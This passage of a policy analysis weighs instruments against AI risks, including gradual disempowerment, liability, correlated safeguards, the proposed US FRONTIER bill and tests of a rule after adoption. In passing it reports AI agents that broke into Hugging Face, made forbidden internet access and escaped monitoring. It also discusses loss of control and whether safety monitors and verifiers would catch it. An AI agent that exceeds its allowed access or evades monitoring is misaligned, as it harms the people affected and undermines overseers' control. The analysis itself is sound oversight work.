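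### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of harm could eventually leave people with no real influence over the societies they live in. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they need human work, which a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, calls the main reason.

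For over a century, about 60 percent of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and ordinary people would have less influence over what companies produce.

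Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that lose this dependence to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect, while automated police and armies would remove the chance that someone refuses an order.

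No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A company that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their say. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

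These figures show how much the economy depends on people today, but not that people's influence is falling. Labour's share of output stayed steady through earlier waves of automation, and a sceptic could expect it to do so again. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.

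### What the critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the companies and machines, so the income from AI would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power.

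According to the notes, it is also unclear how the leaders of a few powerful states and companies could lose control if their AI systems were truthful and did what the leaders wanted, since these leaders would learn what was coming and be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-behaved AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with aims of their own.

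This objection weakens the argument for expecting extinction more than it weakens the argument for acting. A worker who has lost both wages and political influence gains little when a few billionaires keep theirs. Both accounts imply that governments need instruments to spread income and power.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. People form unions, join protest movements and vote for parties that promise to protect them. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses because of its tradition of workers' rights and social security.

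The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the early 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need will fade, organised resistance will weaken as the losses grow.

Much of the disagreement over policy is therefore about timing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. That is sensible if voters can still get a tax or labour law passed then. But if their influence falls along with their wages, a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long.

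### Instruments that might act instead

Some older instruments can influence the employers, owners and officials whose decisions together cause diffuse social harm, but each instrument addresses only part of that harm.

Competition law addresses concentrated power. Authorities can block a merger between a leading developer and a large cloud company, or stop a dominant firm from shutting rivals out. Neither step removes employers' reasons for replacing staff with AI, and stronger competition may give them more reason to cut costs. Competition law can also conflict with efforts to slow the race to develop AI, since adding teams usually raised the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

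Taxes can either discourage an employer from replacing a worker with AI or raise money to support the worker who is replaced. Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year, including $8,000 in employment taxes, and an AI system that does the same job costs $55,000. Abolishing the employment taxes would cut the worker's cost to $52,000, so the employer would save money by keeping the worker. If the AI system's price fell to $10,000, the worker would cost more even without employment taxes. With those taxes still in place, the employer would save $50,000 by replacing the worker. The government could take half of that saving and have $25,000 to support the worker, but this would not preserve the job.

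Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human work. They warn that companies will try harder to avoid such rules the more the rules cost them, and that countries that give up some of AI's benefits may lose ground to those that don't. Redistribution also makes people dependent on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them.

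Legislators could partly address the timing problem by passing a tax now that takes effect automatically if, for example, labour's share of output falls from 60 to 50 percent. Franklin proposes similar triggers tied to what AI systems can do. A later government could repeal the tax, but it would have to do so openly.

Labour policy changes how fast employers replace people and on what terms. A law can require notice, consultation or retraining, and unions can bargain over how a company introduces AI. Franklin would also require employers to report large workforce changes caused by AI, much as banks report their largest exposures. Those reports would mainly help labour ministries see where to send support.

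Limits on government use restrict officials who might otherwise hand policing, justice or military force to AI systems. A law can reserve certain decisions for people, who can refuse an order. However, an officer who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Governments also tend to exempt their security forces. As Schwab and colleagues note, the EU AI Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although a person's ability to refuse an order may matter most in these areas.

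## Choosing a combination of instruments

Once an analyst knows which instruments can reduce a risk, they still have to decide how many to use and which ones work well together.

### How many instruments a government needs

The economist Jan Tinbergen showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent instruments to meet them all. For example, a central bank that can change only one interest rate usually can't hit targets for both inflation and the exchange rate.

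Two instruments count separately only if they reduce risks in different proportions. Suppose a government wants to prevent $9 million of harm from misuse and $9 million from loss of control. Each day of outside testing before a model's release prevents $2 million of harm from misuse and $1 million from loss of control. A more thorough test that prevents $4 million and $2 million does not count as a second instrument, because any mix of the two tests still prevents twice as much harm from misuse as from loss of control. Monitoring the developer's internal agents does count, because each day of it prevents $1 million of harm from misuse and $2 million from loss of control. Three days of the original testing and three of monitoring would meet both targets exactly.

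Tinbergen's rule concerns targets that must be met exactly, but a safety measure can acceptably prevent more harm than planned. Testing alone would also meet both targets if it lasted nine days, but this would take three extra days. The rule matters more when goals conflict. For example, an agreement among leading developers may slow a race but concentrate economic power, and strengthening the agreement makes the concentration worse. The government then needs another instrument, such as merger control, to address that concentration.

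The conditions in the coverage table suggest which instruments to pair. Liability can reduce the risk of loss of control only if outsiders learn what happened, which they can do through mandatory incident reports. Staged release allows more time for repairs, but the people who make them need funding. If nothing available can meet an instrument's condition for a given risk, it adds little to the package for that risk.

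### When instruments help or cancel each other

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that liability and safety regulation can be complements, though economists had often treated them as substitutes. A company can't be sure how much care a court will demand, so negligence law alone may lead it to take too little care or too much.

Suppose basic precautions cost a company $2 million and leave $5 million in expected harm from injuries, while thorough ones cost $4 million and leave $2 million. Thorough precautions are better for society because the total cost is $6 million instead of $7 million. But if courts would find the company negligent 30 percent of the time after basic precautions and 10 percent after thorough ones, the company expects to pay $3.5 million in precautions and damages with the basic option and $4.2 million with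 the thorough one. It chooses the basic option unless a regulator requires more.

Kolstad and colleagues concluded that regulation can correct such errors, and that the regulator should set a lower minimum than it would if regulation were used alone. Liability still gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum.

A compliance defence, a rule that a company isn't liable if it has followed the regulations, can remove a company's reason to take precautions beyond those the regulations require. If a test that isn't required would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of injuries, a company with this defence saves $1 million by skipping it. Companies value the certainty, and the defence does little damage if the regulations already require every worthwhile precaution. But regulators are unlikely to keep their rules that complete for a technology that changes every few months.

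Incident reports give injured people evidence for liability claims, but the fear of lawsuits can discourage reporting. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a report as evidence while still letting them demand the underlying logs in court. This would reduce the fear but not remove it, because victims could still learn from a published report that they might have grounds to sue.

### Three safeguards that share one test

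Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each stops 70 percent of dangerous failures. If they work independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose all three safeguards rely on the same test by the developer to identify what is dangerous. In 20 percent of cases the test gives a misleading result, and all three fail. In the other 80 percent they work as before. The share that gets through is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.027), or about 22 percent.

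| Arrangement | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| One safeguard that doesn't depend on the test | 30% |
| Three independent safeguards | 2.7% |
| Three safeguards that share the test | 22% |
| Four safeguards that share the test | 21% |
| Three safeguards that fail together only if two independent tests both mislead | 6.6% |

Three instruments that rely on one source of information may therefore reduce risk little more than one would. In this example, they do no better than a single independent safeguard that stops 78 percent of failures. Adding a fourth safeguard barely helps, but adding a second test with the same 20 percent error rate cuts the remaining failures by more than two-thirds.

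The second test has to be independent. An outside evaluator who studies only the transcripts that a developer selects will miss whatever the developer left out. An analyst can check for this weakness by asking, for each instrument in a package, who has to notice the problem first. If it is always the developer, the package needs another source of information, such as an evaluator with direct access to the logs, protected whistleblowers or the victims of an attack.

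### What the FRONTIER bill would change

The federal FRONTIER bill combines several instruments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, each adding to the one below.

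| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit of compliance with it, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
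| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. Suppose, as before, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in sales and that the government would discover half of all concealed incidents. After 40 days, the expected fine for concealing the incident would then match the sales lost by reporting it.

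The bill's definition of an incident is also broader than the states'. Loss of control and unauthorised access to weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified, and the forbidden internet access an OpenAI team saw in May might have too. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent that briefly crossed a boundary was still under control.

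The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. An order would not bind third parties who had already downloaded published weights. Such orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground.

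### Which risks the bill reaches

The bill uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as the state laws, which apply to a single incident. Two hundred cyberattacks that each cost $10 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold.

| Test risk | Does the bill reach it? | Through whose decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | No, because each case is too small | Nobody's |
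| Misuse by an attacker | Partly, for very large attacks | Developers who test models and secure weights, and the Secretary |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Yes, including internal use | Staff who report incidents, verifiers, and the Secretary |
| Racing | A little, by binding the main American competitors to similar duties | Executives who can see audit results from rivals |
| Diffuse social harm | No, because it has no single incident | Nobody's |

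The bill is strongest against loss of control, but some of its parts rely on the developer for information. Incident reports depend on what the developer notices, and the yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed verifiers are a better second source. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, assess whether the framework and monitoring are adequate, and report to the government and the company at the same time. In OpenAI's case, a verifier could have objected that the company wasn't running its usual monitoring on the hacking tests. Members of the public could also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have alerted officials before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

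Three things weaken the verifiers. Only the very largest developers need one, and each would choose its own. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, though the government could revoke their licences. And they would apply a loose standard, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, since the expected loss is $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a precaution that would halve the danger.

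The bill gives developers neither immunity nor a compliance defence, so liability would still apply. But it would not protect employees from dismissal if they used the public reporting channel. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), had a section on retaliation against whistleblowers, but they left it out in July.

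### What the override would remove

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Because the bill says "new", those states might be able to argue that laws already in force survive.

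States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own use of AI. The lawsuits over ChatGPT could therefore continue. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that break the reporting and audit rules.

For the largest developers, the federal duties would mostly equal or exceed the state duties they replaced. The override has three other effects that are easier to miss:

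- It covers every AI developer, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. No state could require a catastrophic-risk audit of a small model designed for biology, and the bill wouldn't require one either.
- Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so more models would fall outside both federal and state rules as training becomes more efficient.
- Nothing in the bill delays the override, but large developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. States might have to stop enforcing their rules before the federal ones began.

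Congress could fix all three by limiting the override to developers who are subject to the federal duties, letting officials lower the threshold, and delaying the override until those duties take effect.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly argue for uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Trahan says the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Franklin says it spares smaller firms its heavier duties by tying them to AI spending. The burden of conflicting state laws is modest so far, because New York copied the core of California's law and Illinois mainly added audits. It could grow if other states write their own versions.

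Another argument for the bill is that it would stay relevant as technology changes. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, praises it for not writing today's technical standards into the statute. This argument is convincing for the frameworks, because officials would review their minimum requirements every year, but not for the computing threshold, which can only rise.

Much of the published opposition concerns the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the federal plan "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards" (Your AI Reference, 2026). His objection still applies to the July bill, and is stronger in one respect, because the bill sets no end date for its override of state laws, while the draft's would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Under the bill,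 a state could no longer respond quickly to a disaster by strengthening its audits while Congress debated.

Industry groups have the opposite complaint. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the draft's audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. The July bill addresses much of this concern by letting companies redact what they publish and restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, but those protections also make it harder for the public to check the audits.

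Even one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and only a first step. In August he wanted to add rules on containing models and have the committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules would help at the stage before any report is made.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of them had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass FRONTIER before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the Democrats' large victory in November's elections makes strong AI legislation much more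 likely. A new bill could have a different override, so supporters of stricter rules may see an advantage in waiting. But Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the rules can't wait until 2028.

### Testing a choice after adoption

Whoever adopts an instrument should write down in advance which behaviour it is meant to change, how to measure the change, when to check, and what result would count as failure. Otherwise its supporters can usually find some figure that has improved and cite it as evidence of success. The tests below use illustrative numbers and assume that the waiting period and the reporting duty become law.

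| Instrument | Behaviour that should change | Measure | When to check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, under the EU's new directive | Companies make long conversations safer | Dangerous replies when outsiders run the same 1,000 long conversations each year | December 2028 | Less than a 50% fall |
| Controls on compute, such as the remote-access rule | Foreign data centres stop renting advanced chips to Chinese developers | Estimated chips those developers rent anywhere abroad | November 2027 | Less than a 50% fall |
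| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers notice and report escaped agents sooner | Median time from the first sign in the logs to the report | Two years after the duty starts | More than ten days |
| A waiting period to slow a race | Developers delay using new models for research | Usage logs that outside auditors select | One year after the rule starts | Any main competitor starts early |
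| Safety culture | Staff report warning signs and managers act | Response to 20 harmless warning signs that an outsider plants in test logs | Every six months | Managers act on fewer than 15 |
| Release limits | Attackers get a dangerous ability later | Share of known serious flaws fixed before a similar open-weight model appears | The day that model appears | Less than half |
| Outside defences | Maintainers repair software faster | Share of confirmed serious flaws fixed within 90 days | December 2027 | Less than half |

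Outsiders should collect the figures where possible, because a company that knows what is being measured may improve the figures without reducing the danger. It also helps to compare products that the directive doesn't cover. If dangerous replies fall just as fast in those products, something else probably caused the improvement. Passing the test shows only that behaviour changed, so an analyst still has to check whether the harm fell.

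### When the risky activity moves

A rule can change the behaviour of everyone it covers and still fail because of displacement, where the risky activity moves to a place or firm that the rule doesn't cover. After the first export controls, for example, Chinese developers rented chips abroad. Under FRONTIER, a developer might train a specialised model just below 10^26 operations. Splitting a company in two would be less useful, because the bill counts affiliated firms' revenue and spending together.

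Suppose developers carry out 100 risky projects a year, 80 of them at firms that a new rule covers. The rule halves the number at those firms to 40, but 30 of the other 40 move to firms it doesn't cover. The total falls only from 100 to 90, so counting projects only at covered firms would overstate the rule's effect.

The danger may even have grown. If a project at an uncovered firm is twice as risky, because the firm has weaker security and fewer safety staff, total risk has risen from 120 units to 140. The test must therefore count activity both inside and outside the rule's reach. Uncovered firms have no duty to report their activity, so officials may have to estimate it from chip sales, cloud records or newly published models.
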